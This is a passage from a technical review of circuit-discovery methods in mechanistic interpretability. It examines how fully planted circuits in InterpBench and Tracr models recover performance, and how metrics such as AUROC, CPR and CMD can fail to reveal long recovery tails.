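| 8: copy the input | 0.01 | 0.00 | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| 11: count words by length | 0.00 | 0.11 | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| 13: trend of a number sequence | 0.00 | 0.00 | 95.9% | 94.3% |
| 18: rare, common or frequent tokens | 0.01 | 0.11 | 94.9% | 91.3% |
| 19: remove consecutive duplicates | 0.00 | 0.07 | 82.9% | 52.7% |
| 20: detect spam keywords | 0.00 | 0.10 | 100% | 99.5% |
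| 21: extract unique tokens | 0.04 | 0.11 | 88.9% | 54.4% |
| 26: repeat tokens in a cascade | 0.00 | 0.01 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 29: abbreviate tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 74.1% | 89.1% |
| 33: odd or even word length | 0.00 | 0.00 | 91.3% | 90.0% |
| 34: vowels to consonants | 0.00 | 0.00 | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| 35: alternate capitals | 0.00 | 0.00 | 91.5% | 98.9% |
| 36: sentiment from emojis | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |
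| 37: reverse words, with exceptions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 83.7% | 54.8% |

When the nodes outside the circuit were set to their average values, the classification models kept between 63.2% and 100% of their accuracy, with a median of about 90%. Only two kept all of it. Both regression models did much worse. Setting the outside nodes to zero did more damage than using their averages in ten models and less in four.

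These accuracies understate how far the planted circuit falls short, because even a fully ablated model gets some answers right. The published results don't include that baseline, but the single-node results allow a rough guess. In case 26, averaging the circuit's nodes one at a time leaves 43% of answers correct. If the fully ablated model also scores 43%, then 64.1% accuracy corresponds to a recovery of (0.641 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43), or 0.37. The same calculation for case 33 gives 0.84. In both cases, the planted circuit is missing much more than the last few per cent of recovery.

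The main puzzle is why the single and joint results differ so much. In case 8, no outside node affects more than about 1% of outputs by itself, but averaging all of them makes 37% wrong. Most of the damage must therefore come from losing several nodes together.

### How a cutoff can turn an error into total failure

The 0% accuracy for case 3 depends on the cutoff of 0.05. If the circuit alone gave every answer 0.06 too high, its accuracy would be 0%, but its mean squared error would be only 0.0036. If the full model made no errors and the fully ablated model had a mean squared error of 0.09, the circuit's recovery would still be 96%.

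Gupta and colleagues rescored the real case 3 model, with its outside nodes averaged, at wider tolerances:

| Tolerance | Outputs counted as correct |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 28.9% |
| 0.25 | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.9% |

So the circuit still computes something related to the right answer. About 55% of its outputs are off by between 0.1 and 0.25, and another 15% by between 0.25 and 0.5. But these errors are sizeable, because the correct answer is always a fraction between 0 and 1. With the same invented baseline of 0.09, a constant error of 0.2 would give a recovery of only 56%. The widest tolerance tests very little, since a model that answered 0.5 to every input would score 100%.

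Almost no outputs are within 0.05 of the right value, which is also odd. If the errors were scattered around zero, some answers would be nearly correct. This suggests that the ablation shifts nearly every output, possibly in the same direction. If the direction is the same, restoring one constant might repair much of the damage. The signs of the errors would help to settle this, but Gupta and colleagues published only the sizes.

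Classification has the opposite problem, because accuracy can stay unchanged when the score drops. Cases 20 and 36 have 100% accuracy, but their scores could still have dropped. Neither accuracy measure can replace a recovery curve based on loss.

### Why the accuracy falls

One possible cause is backup behaviour among the spare nodes. The one-at-a-time swaps used to train these 16 models would not penalise it. Cases 8 and 26 fit this explanation, but Gupta and colleagues don't show that a particular node takes over from another.

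Small contributions from many nodes would produce the same results without any backups, and they would be a real tail created by training. The low values of d are evidence against large contributions of this kind, but they cover only five tasks, and many small effects can still add up.

Gupta and colleagues emphasise a third possibility, that ablating many nodes at once pushes the activations into a range the model never normally enters. Suppose two spare heads each output +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an MLP in the circuit works as long as at least one of those outputs is not zero. The MLP still works after resampling both heads or replacing one head's output with its average, but replacing both outputs with their averages gives it two zeros and stops it working. The planted circuit would then fail even though the heads carry no information that the task needs.

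Normalisation, a common source of such disturbance, can't be responsible here. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* notes that InterpBench's Tracr-derived models have no normalisation layers. Removing components therefore can't change how the model rescales the rest, whereas it did in the pruned language-model circuits.

Zeroing a node removes any constant it outputs, which explains part of the damage from zeroing. In case 21, accuracy is 88.9% with averages and 54.4% with zeros, and a missing constant could account for much of that gap. It can't easily explain the original fall from 100% to 88.9%, because averaging a constant leaves it unchanged, unless the constant differs between token positions and the average pools them. Constants also can't explain cases 29 and 35, where zeroing did less harm than averaging and the averages themselves seem to be the problem.

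The labels could also be wrong. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the zero-ablation results may mean that their circuits are "not entirely true". But if the labels had left out an essential node, resampling that node alone should have broken many outputs, and resampling individual nodes outside the circuit never did. The labels may instead include unnecessary nodes. In case 8, resampling one node inside the planted circuit has no measured effect. Leaving an extra node intact shouldn't cause a shortfall, though it would affect the score of a search method that is judged on finding every labelled component.

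Backups, small contributions and unnatural averages all remain plausible causes of the tail, and the cause may differ between models. Backups or small contributions would mean that part of the tail comes from the model itself, while unnatural averages would make it an artifact of the measurement.

### Two tests that would separate the causes

The most useful missing experiment is joint resampling, which would run the planted circuit on one input and take the activations of all the other nodes from a second input. Those activations would form a combination that occurs when the model runs normally, and any constants would be preserved. If accuracy returned to nearly 100%, that would mean the averages had caused the drop. If it stayed low, either the model would be relying on information outside the circuit or the labels would be wrong.

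Resampling can still feed the circuit an unfamiliar mixture of values from the two inputs. A comparison with InterpBench's 69 later models would help here, because their training swapped random subsets of unaligned nodes together. The main explanations predict different results:

| Cause | Averaging all outside nodes | Resampling all outside nodes | Resampling them in a jointly trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
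| Backups or small contributions | Drop | Drop | Little or no drop |
| Unnatural averages | Drop | Little or no drop | Little or no drop |
| Labels that don't match the trained circuit | Drop | Drop | Drop |

Backups and small contributions share a row because joint training discourages both. To tell them apart, researchers could swap one node at a time and record the loss instead of the answer. Swapping a node that makes a small contribution would change the loss immediately, while swapping a backup would change it only if the node it backs up had already been swapped.

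Gupta and colleagues report no joint resampling or joint ablation for the later models. They give strict accuracies (SIIA) for these models, nearly all above 99.9%. If those figures come from swapping random subsets, as in training, they show that losing about half of the outside nodes does little harm. They would still be weak evidence about the effect of losing all of them.

The two groups also contain different tasks. Many of the later programs only apply a function to each number, such as cubing it or adding 1. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* set aside 48 InterpBench models as duplicates because they had the same circuits as 8 others. Higher accuracy in the later group could therefore come from easier programs instead of better training.

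A fairer comparison would use the same program trained both ways. InterpBench already comes close to providing this. Case 39 is a jointly trained model for `frac_prevs` on longer sequences, and the list of later models includes another version of case 19's task, which is to remove consecutive duplicates. The trained models and their circuit labels are public, and the models are small, so the experiment would need little computing power.

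### Checking the full model first

The test also assumes that the full model performs the task, but SIIT can fail to produce a model that does. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* tried to add 30 programs to InterpBench. Only 8 of the trained transformers passed a check that reloaded their saved weights, ran them on held-out inputs and compared their behaviour with that of the original programs.

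The paper doesn't explain why the 21 models failed this check. The programs may be hard to fit into the components SIIT assigns them, or the training settings may have been wrong. Gupta and colleagues tried several loss weights and up to 3,000 passes through the data for their later models, so some of the failed candidates might succeed with more tuning. Training ordinary transformers of the same size on the same programs would help distinguish these explanations. If they also failed, the planted circuit would probably not be the obstacle.

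Screening out models that never learned the program matters because recovery compares the circuit with the full model, whether or not the full model is right. If a transformer answers correctly on 80% of inputs and its planted circuit alone gives exactly the same outputs, recovery is 1 even though the transformer never learned the program.

Passing the check doesn't show that the planted circuit works alone, because the check leaves every component intact. A model could reproduce the program perfectly while depending on nodes outside the circuit. The 8 new models would still need the joint ablation test before anyone could use them to measure a tail.

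## Do search methods stop at the planted circuit?

A perfect search method would rank every planted edge above every other edge. Its recovery curve would then reach the planted circuit's recovery at exactly the planted size.

Most comparisons of search methods on known circuits report edge AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Researchers take a series of circuits from small to large and plot the share of all planted edges that each circuit includes against the share of all outside edges it includes. If the method ranks every edge, the area under the curve equals the probability that a random planted edge ranks above a random outside edge. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5.

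### Compiled models

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr models, `frac_prevs` (which they call tracr-xproportion) and tracr-reverse, which reverses a list. The reference circuits have 10 and 15 edges, respectively. The `frac_prevs` count is higher than the four working edges described earlier because their graph has separate nodes for each head's queries, keys and values.

With zero ablation, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly. Conmy and colleagues report that this happened at any threshold above zero, although a large enough threshold would presumably remove planted edges too. Idle components in a compiled model already output zero, so zeroing them changes nothing, but cutting a planted edge removes a value that the output depends on. The effects therefore fall into two well-separated groups, and the search stops at the planted circuit without any tuning.

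Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over edges, also perfectly recovers the circuits of two Tracr models, according to the 2024 paper by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues that introduced it.

ACDC did much worse on the same two models when Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with those from another input. They ran the same comparison on three circuits that researchers had worked out by hand in language models:

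| Circuit | ACDC's edge AUROC, resample ablation | ACDC's edge AUROC, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| tracr-xproportion | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| tracr-reverse | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Range of years | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 |

Zero ablation gives perfect scores on the compiled models but lower scores on the language models, where it also destroys information that resampling preserves. A method's success on compiled models under zero ablation is therefore weak evidence about how it will do elsewhere.

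According to the paper's main text, ACDC scored best on tracr-reverse, but in the paper's tables HISP scored higher, at 0.577. HISP uses gradients to estimate each node's importance. Subnetwork Probing (SP), which learns a mask over nodes, scored 0.193.

The way Conmy and colleagues drew the curve may partly explain why ACDC's 0.200 is so far below chance. ACDC returns one circuit per threshold instead of a full ranking, which leaves gaps between the points. Conmy and colleagues filled each gap pessimistically, as if all the outside edges in it came before any of the planted ones. In an invented example, ACDC finds 3 of the 15 planted edges and no outside edges at every threshold except the one that keeps the whole model. The area under the pessimistic curve is 3/15, or 0.2, while joining the same points with straight lines gives 0.6.

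The low scores also don't show that the compiled models have a tail. Resampling hides edges that carry the same values on both inputs, and missing these edges lowers AUROC without reducing recovery. Conmy and colleagues randomised the positions in the corrupted inputs, which avoided this problem for edges that carry only positions, but edges that carry constants would still look irrelevant.

Choosing nodes instead of edges can also make a circuit look too large. With zero ablation, SP perfectly separated planted nodes from the others in both Tracr models, but its edge AUROCs were only 0.829 and 0.801. Conmy and colleagues turned the nodes SP chose into an edge circuit by keeping every connection between them, including those the program never uses. A recovery curve drawn this way could reach full recovery with exactly the right nodes and still show more edges than the planted circuit has.

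### Five methods on trained models

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on InterpBench's 16 main models: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG with ten points on its integration path, SP with node masks, and SP with edge masks. All five can treat a head's queries, keys and values separately, but SIIT plants circuits at the level of whole heads. Gupta and colleagues therefore counted a head as found if a method selected any of these parts.

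They published the AUROCs as box plots and compared the methods statistically. The effect size in this table is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, with ties counted as half:

| Method compared with ACDC | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| SP on edges | 0.541 | 0.028 |
| SP on nodes | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
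| EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 |

ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and node-level SP. Its difference from EAP-IG was not significant (p = 0.099, 16 models), and Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a non-significant difference across 16 models can't establish that the two methods are equal.

The table's results also seem inconsistent, because ACDC differs significantly from edge-level SP but not from EAP-IG, even though the effect size for EAP-IG is larger. This is probably because the p-values come from a paired test, which compares two methods on the same model, although Gupta and colleagues name an unpaired one, the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test. With 16 scores per method, that unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.7 for an effect size of 0.541. Their smallest p-value, 0.000031 for edge-level SP against EAP,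 also equals 2/2¹⁶, the lowest possible value in a two-sided signed-rank test on 16 pairs. If they used that test, edge-level SP beat EAP on every model, and ACDC's advantage over edge-level SP would be small but fairly consistent.

ACDC was not always the best method. On case 33, which checks whether a word has an odd or even number of letters, every method except EAP beat it. Gupta and colleagues leave explaining this to future work.

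They inspected the models and found very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the models to 100% on both accuracy targets. They suggest this could explain why EAP and SP did worse than ACDC, which doesn't use gradients. A confident model does have a nearly flat loss. With the two-answer loss used earlier, log(1 + e^(−m)), the gradient's size is 0.0067 when the score m is 5 and 0.000045 when it is 10.

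But small gradients could change the ranking only if they were uneven across prompts, since dividing every edge's score by 1,000 leaves the order the same. EAP averages its scores over many prompts, so in this example a prompt with a score of 5 would have about 150 times as much weight as one with a score of 10. The ranking would mostly reflect the few prompts on which the model was least confident. EAP-IG should be less affected because its path includes partly corrupted prompts, on which the model is less certain and the gradient is larger.

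ACDC also had more trouble with trained models than with compiled ones. Its edge AUROC was at least as high on the Tracr version as on the SIIT version in all but five cases. This suggests that more natural weights make a circuit harder to find even when the model implements the same algorithm.

However, the AUROC may underrate the search methods on some of these models, because it counts every edge outside the planted circuit as a mistake. As the previous section described, the planted circuits in most of the 16 models lose accuracy when everything else is ablated. If some nodes outside the circuit help the model compute its output, a method that includes their edges has found part of the real mechanism, but including them lowers its score.

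### New methods and reruns on 16 held-out cases

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* repeated the comparison in 2026 on a different set of models and added two new methods that use ideas from machine learning on graphs.

Graph Circuit Learning (GCL) trains a neural network on models whose planted circuits are known, then applies it to new models. For each edge, the network receives the clean and corrupted activations and the gradient. Through message passing, an edge's score can also depend on information from connected edges. This could help with interactions that single-edge scores miss, such as the OR gates described earlier.

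The other method adapts PGExplainer, a technique for explaining the predictions of graph neural networks. A small network scores each edge from the transformer's weights, and training adjusts the scores so that the masked transformer gives the same output as the full one. Training needs no known circuits, but each transformer needs a new scoring network.

The researchers trained GCL on 25 cases and tested all the methods on 16 others, 15 of them from InterpBench. They kept closely related programs and identical circuits out of the test set if they appeared in the training set. The test models have between 110 and 1,520 edges, with a median of 262. These are the results for the new methods:

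| Method | Median edge AUROC | Mean edge AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GCL | 0.946 | 0.903 |
| GCL without message passing | 0.926 | 0.877 |
| Adapted PGExplainer | 0.950 | 0.920 |

EAP-IG had the highest median, followed by the adapted PGExplainer and then GCL. ACDC and plain EAP had slightly lower medians than GCL. The researchers present their results as preliminary and don't claim that GCL is the strongest method.

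Small differences between these medians mean little. GCL's results varied between training runs, and the team evaluated 46 GCL configurations. They chose one by cross-validation, without using the test cases, but another reached a higher median of 0.962 on those cases. The gap between the two medians is almost as large as the apparent benefit of message passing.

Plain EAP's result is harder to reconcile with Gupta and colleagues' comparison, where it was clearly the weakest method. The two studies used different models and procedures. For each method, the 2026 study used validation data to choose between signed and absolute scores and between two ways of turning scores into circuits. It also measured AUROC at only ten circuit sizes. Any of these differences could have helped EAP, so its weakness in the earlier comparison may not generalize to other models with planted circuits.

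The result most relevant to the tail comes from a stricter test, which limited each method to circuits no larger than the planted one. It measured precision (the share of selected edges that belong to the planted circuit) and recall (the share of planted edges that the method selected). GCL had a median precision of 0.534 and a median recall of 0.462. So in half of the test cases it missed more than half of the planted edges, even though its median AUROC was 0.946.

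ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG did better than GCL on both measures, even though two of them had slightly lower AUROCs. Without message passing, GCL's precision fell to 0.381 and its recall to 0.300. Its AUROC fell much less, from 0.946 to 0.926, which suggests that message passing helps mainly near the top of the ranking, where a compact circuit has to come from.

This test also sets the size limit using the known circuit, which a researcher would not normally have. In an ordinary language model, the researcher would have to decide when to stop, usually by looking at the recovery curve.

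### Why AUROC does not measure a tail

Two rankings with the same AUROC can have tails of very different lengths. Suppose a model has 100 edges, 10 of them planted, and every planted edge is necessary for full recovery. Pairing each planted edge with each outside edge gives 10 × 90 = 900 pairs, and AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the planted edge ranks higher.

Two rankings of the same 100 edges, ten of them planted, can have the same AUROC but differ in how many edges full recovery takes. In the first ranking, nine planted edges come first and the tenth comes last, below all 90 outside edges. In the second, nine outside edges come first, followed by all ten planted edges. Each ranking puts 90 of the 900 pairs of one planted and one outside edge in the wrong order, so both have an AUROC of 0.90. But full recovery takes all 100 edges with the first ranking and only 19 with the second.

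The same reasoning gives limits for any complete ranking. Let K be the number of planted edges, M the number of outside edges and A the AUROC. On average, a planted edge has (1 − A) × M outside edges above it. Let F be the number of outside edges above the lowest-ranked planted edge. Then

(1 − A) × M ≤ F ≤ the smaller of M and K × (1 − A) × M

The lower limit holds because the lowest-ranked planted edge has at least as many outside edges above it as the average planted edge does. The upper limit is reached when every misordered pair involves that lowest-ranked edge. A circuit needs K + F edges to include the whole planted circuit.

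These limits are wide even for a high AUROC. The planted circuit in the median test case of the 2026 study contains 5.7% of the edges, which would be about 15 in a model with 262. With a complete ranking and an AUROC of 0.946, an average of about 13 edges from outside the circuit would rank above each planted edge. Including the whole planted circuit could take as few as 29 edges or as many as 215, 82% of the model.

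A low-ranked planted edge doesn't always cause a tail, because the model may work without it. In InterpBench's case 8, for example, one planted node has no measured effect. If every planted edge is in a single chain, one missing edge can stop the whole computation. The recovery curve would then stay near zero until that edge was added and then jump to the planted circuit's recovery, instead of rising quickly and levelling off.

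The ten circuit sizes in the 2026 study are also too coarse to show the order of edges at the end of the ranking. The smallest circuit has 0.1% of the model's edges, and the two largest have 50% and 100%. In a model with 110 edges, the two largest circuits therefore have 55 and 110 edges. A planted edge gives the same AUROC whether it ranks 56th or 110th, although the tail would be twice as long if it ranked 110th.

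The choice of sizes also affects which method looks best. When the researchers used every distinct score as a cutoff, ACDC had the highest median AUROC, and the adapted PGExplainer fell below GCL. Removing message passing also lowered GCL's score more, from 0.945 to 0.858. The researchers still prefer the ten sizes because they let every method be compared at the same circuit sizes. ACDC and SP produce only 16 points each from their parameter sweeps, so using every cutoff gives them much coarser curves than the other methods.

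### Measuring the recovery curve directly

MIB, the 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, has two scores based on recovery. Both use the whole curve, with circuit size k measured as a share of the model's edges and f(C_k) as the recovery of the circuit at that size:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk, from k = 0 to 1

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, from k = 0 to 1

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the recovery curve. Higher is better, and a circuit can raise its score by outperforming the full model. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and a recovery of 1. Zero is best, and CMD penalises a circuit for scoring above the full model as well as below it. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that help with a task and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including components that work against the right answer.

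They estimate both areas from the same ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. They join neighbouring points with straight lines.

These scores come closer to measuring a tail than AUROC does, but they can't isolate one. Consider two invented curves:

| Share of edges in the circuit | Recovery, long tail | Recovery, no tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 5% | 0.9 | 0 |
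| 10% to 50% | 0.9 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| **CMD** | **0.075** | **0.074** |

The model with the long tail recovers 90% of its performance almost immediately but still lacks the last 10% when its circuit includes half of the edges. The other model's circuit works perfectly once it includes 10% of the edges. Their CMD scores are almost identical, and so are their CPR scores.

A circuit search can score a very good CMD even when recovery has a long tail. If recovery reached 0.96 with 0.1% of the edges and stayed there until half the edges were intact, CMD would be only 0.03. That tail would resemble the one Elimadi found in the standard GPT-2. To detect it, researchers would have to publish the recovery at each circuit size, or the size at which recovery first passes 95% or 99%.

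Mueller and colleagues trained a model to perform IOI with a planted circuit, following the InterpBench approach. They report edge AUROC for this model, which is a sensible test of whether a method finds the right edges, but they don't report either recovery score. The model is the only one in the benchmark where researchers could compare those scores with a planted circuit.

The IOI results show how different the two kinds of score can be. In this table, EAP-IG appears in two versions, one that averages gradients between corrupted and clean inputs and one that does so between corrupted and clean activations. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) learns a mask over edges:

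| Method | Edge AUROC, planted model (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP, searching with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
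| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching on nodes | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

Exact patching has the best CMD on GPT-2 small but the worst AUROC on the planted model, where it does worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons for its uneven results. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each edge separately, so it can miss interactions. An AUROC of 0.28 suggests that many planted edges were near the bottom of the ranking. This could happen if the method ranked edges by signed effect and corrupting those edges raised the score.

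By contrast, searching with mean ablation improves EAP's AUROC on the planted model but makes its CMD on GPT-2 much worse, probably because the CMD test uses resampling. Because the models differ, these results don't prove that AUROC and recovery conflict on the same circuit. The AUROC column also comes from a single model, where random scores reached only 0.44 instead of their expected average of 0.5, so the gap between 0.71 and 0.73 is not meaningful.

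The 2026 study is more useful here because it calculated both kinds of score on the same 16 models. On AUROC and average precision, GCL was similar to edge-level SP and better than node-level SP, but both versions of SP beat GCL on CPR and CMD. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* attributes this to GCL learning to identify planted edges, while SP learns a mask that preserves the model's behaviour.

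This is good evidence that circuits can recover behaviour well without closely matching the planted circuit. If some nodes outside the planted circuit help recover the behaviour, a method that optimises recovery may find a circuit of the same size that recovers more than the planted circuit, which would make the search shortfall negative.

Combining methods into an ensemble can reduce ranking errors. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues explored this in the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a competition based on MIB. An ensemble could shorten a tail if its methods misplace different edges. Suppose two methods each rank 100 edges, ten of them planted. Each method puts nine planted edges at the top and one at the bottom, but the misplaced edge differs between them. If the ensemble gives each edge the better of its two ranks, all ten planted edges come first. If it averages the ranks, the two misplaced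 edges end up near the middle, and the tail is only about half as long.

A higher CPR or a lower CMD would not show whether an ensemble had shortened a tail in this way. Showing that requires recovery curves with the planted circuit's size marked, but the comparisons described here mostly report AUROCs or areas. Gupta and colleagues come close by plotting the accuracy of circuits that ACDC found in InterpBench models, with the rejected nodes mean-ablated. But they plot accuracy against ACDC's threshold, which doesn't correspond to a fixed number of edges.

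The 2026 study has nearly everything needed for such a curve. Its code is public, its planted circuits have known sizes, and its CPR and CMD calculations already measure recovery at ten sizes. Researchers would need to add the planted size and more sizes above 50% to these, and run the planted circuit through the same test. They could then calculate the planted-circuit shortfall and the search shortfall.

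## The same task in compiled, planted and ordinarily trained models

To find out whether ordinary training lengthens the tail, researchers need to compare a planted model with an ordinarily trained model that does the same task, searching and testing the two models in the same way. Measuring both shortfalls in the planted model alone wouldn't show this. Gupta and colleagues came closest to making this comparison, but their aim was to check how realistic their models are.

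### Accuracy across ACDC thresholds

The study compared compiled Tracr models with SIIT models and with "natural" models, trained only to give the right answers. For some tasks it also included a model trained with plain IIT. All the models for a task had the Tracr model's architecture, so differences in the number of edges could not affect the result. The SIIT models were therefore not the ones in InterpBench, which usually have extra heads.

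Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on each model at a range of thresholds. At each threshold, they mean-ablated the nodes that ACDC had rejected and measured the accuracy of what was left. They plotted the full curves for three randomly chosen tasks and report that the SIIT curves followed the natural ones more closely than the Tracr curves did. The SIIT models were also closer to the natural ones in accuracy averaged over thresholds on the 16 main tasks, and in the correlations between curves on 11 randomly chosen tasks.

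For five tasks they also published the average correlation between each pair of model types. A separate comparison covers the weights of one model of each type, all for `frac_prevs`. It uses the KL divergence between histograms of the weights, where 0 means identical histograms:

| Models compared | Correlation of accuracy curves | Divergence of weight histograms |
|---|---|---|
| Natural and Tracr | 0.57 | 6.87 |
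| Natural and SIIT | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Natural and IIT | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Tracr and SIIT | 0.64 | 9.83 |
| Tracr and IIT | 0.56 | 9.89 |
| SIIT and IIT | 0.79 | 0.04 |

The SIIT model is trained to implement the same circuit as the Tracr model, but its accuracy curves look more like the natural model's. A model's response to pruning therefore depends on more than its circuit.

This is weak evidence against the view that spread-out computation dominates the natural curves. SIIT penalises contributions from outside the circuit, so if that view were right, the SIIT curves should look more like the compiled ones. However, plain IIT leaves the outside nodes free to contribute, and its curves match the natural ones slightly better, which hints at the opposite. Gupta and colleagues think the unrestricted nodes are the likely reason, but they consider the difference between SIIT and IIT, which comes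 from five tasks, too small to support a substantial claim.

The histograms are weaker evidence about circuits because they cover only one weight matrix, the one that produces the first MLP's output, and ignore where each weight sits. Shuffling the entries of that matrix would ruin the model but leave the histogram unchanged. The divergences show that SIIT weights have realistic sizes, but the computation could still be laid out unrealistically.

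### Why similar curves need not have similar tails

The correlation between two curves doesn't depend on their height or scale. Suppose a natural model's accuracy is 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% at four successive thresholds, and a planted model's is 60%, 55%, 50% and 35%. The correlation is exactly 1, although the planted model's accuracy never exceeds 60%.

Averaging over thresholds can also hide a tail. Of the two GPT-2 models that Elimadi compared, the standard one had a much longer tail than the adversarially trained one, but its area under the recovery curve was higher (0.87 versus 0.60) because it did better with small circuits.

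An ACDC threshold doesn't determine the circuit's size either. On classification tasks, it limits the change in the model's predicted probabilities, and that change depends on how confident the model is. Training raises confidence, whereas Tracr only sets the weights so that the right label scores highest. In an invented example, a compiled model scores the right answer 1 point above the wrong one, and a trained model scores it 10 points above. Cutting a certain edge halves the gap in both, but the KL divergence is 0.026 in the compiled model and 0.006 in the trained one. At a threshold of 0.01, ACDC would keep the edge in the compiled model and remove it from the trained one.

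The curves can also show only a short tail, because ACDC chooses edges but the accuracy test removes whole nodes, and the Tracr architectures have few nodes. The compiled `frac_prevs` model, for example, has two attention heads and two MLPs. A long series of superfluous edges between those components wouldn't appear on the curve.

Mean ablation changes nothing in a Tracr model's idle components, but averaging several nodes at once can disturb a trained model, so a drop in that model's accuracy could be an artifact of the test.

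Trained weights make the search harder, and ACDC usually did better on Tracr models than on SIIT models. SIIT and natural models might therefore have similar curves because ACDC makes similar mistakes on both. That would fit the view that the search creates the tail, but the experiment can't confirm it, because nobody knows the right circuit for the natural models.

### Recovery by size in planted models

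*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* avoids the threshold problem by measuring recovery at fixed circuit sizes, though only in models with planted circuits. CMD (the area between the recovery curve and full recovery) averaged 0.043 for ACDC and 0.054 for EAP-IG across the 16 test models.

These areas are too small to include much of a long tail. Suppose recovery stays at 0 until a circuit has 2% of the edges, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 6.6%. CMD would be 0.02 + 0.023 = 0.043, the same as ACDC's average. The median planted circuit has 5.7% of the edges, so recovery in this example is complete just above the planted size. ACDC's choices of edges roughly fit this curve. At 2% of the edges, its circuits contained a median of 10% of the planted edges, and at 10% they contained 98%. A small tail could still go undetected, as with any CMD score.

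The result is also relevant to the large losses that Gupta and colleagues found when they averaged everything outside the planted circuit. In the 2026 study, edges outside a circuit carried their values from a corrupted input, and fairly compact circuits recovered nearly everything, as one would expect if unnatural averages caused much of the damage. But this result doesn't test the planted circuits on their own. When ACDC's circuits had 10% of the edges, about two-thirds of those edges came from outside the planted circuit, and some of them may have helped. The two studies also used different sets of models.

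These areas also can't be compared with those for language models, because they depend on the circuit's share of the graph. In a model with 262 edges, a 15-edge circuit takes up 5.7% of the graph, and the curve loses area before the circuit is complete. In GPT-2 small, 15 edges would be 0.05% of the graph, so EAP-IG's CMD of 0.03 on that model is not necessarily better than 0.054.

### What planted models leave out

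The results of even a perfect comparison on InterpBench's tasks might not apply to language models. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and that each performs only one algorithm. The largest planted circuit in the 2026 study's test set has 66 edges, while circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small often have more than a thousand.

The single task matters more for the tail than the model's size does. In a language model, components that serve other tasks can have side effects, which a model with one task lacks. If those side effects make up most of the last few per cent in GPT-2, an InterpBench model would have a short tail for a reason unrelated to search. Gupta and colleagues suggest training future models on many circuits at once, which would let researchers test this.

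The labels are also coarse, because SIIT plants circuits at the level of whole heads. If a method selects an edge into a planted head's queries but misses the edge from the same source into its values, the labels can't show whether the missing edge matters. Studies of language models often count these edges separately, so part of a tail in those studies may consist of connections that InterpBench merges into one.

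### More than one faithful circuit

A deeper objection is that an ordinary model may have no single circuit for the planted one to represent. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues tested this on an MLP trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The MLP was small enough for them to run every possible circuit on its own and see which ones gave the right answers. They also listed Boolean formulas for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched the formulas' steps.

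Neither approach led to a unique explanation. Different circuits could compute XOR, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and a single formula could match several parts of the network. Méloux and colleagues tried every circuit, so these results aren't due to a poor search. They note that their method undercounts the possible interpretations because it excludes those in which one logic gate spans several neurons.

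Whether multiple circuits produce a tail depends on how the model combines them. Take an invented network that adds two parts:

- Part 1: max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)
- Part 2: (a + b) − 2 · max(0, a + b − 1)

Each part equals 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise, so the whole network outputs 2 or 0. If any output above 0.5 counts as "true", either part is always right on its own, so the network has two complete circuits by accuracy, with no component in common. But each part recovers only half of the output score, and the other part contributes the rest.

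If a final step caps the output at 1, either part alone gives full recovery, so a compact circuit exists. But a search method may score edges in both parts similarly and select half of each part. Its recovery curve would then stay low until one part was complete, even though training had not spread the computation across many edges.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports a similar result in GPT-2. The researchers trained a mask to select a small set of edges for IOI, with all other edges set to zero. They then repeated the search with an extra penalty for reusing edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, about 4% of the model each, and both chose the right name on every prompt. They shared only 96 edges, but two random sets of those sizes would share even fewer, about 46.

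The team then found 20 circuits. As they added more, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with only three edges, and could still find another good circuit after ruling out any one of those edges. They conclude that models have many valid mechanisms for a task, and argue that this follows from the enormous number of possible subgraphs in a large network. They also criticise benchmarks based on Tracr and InterpBench for assuming there is one correct circuit.

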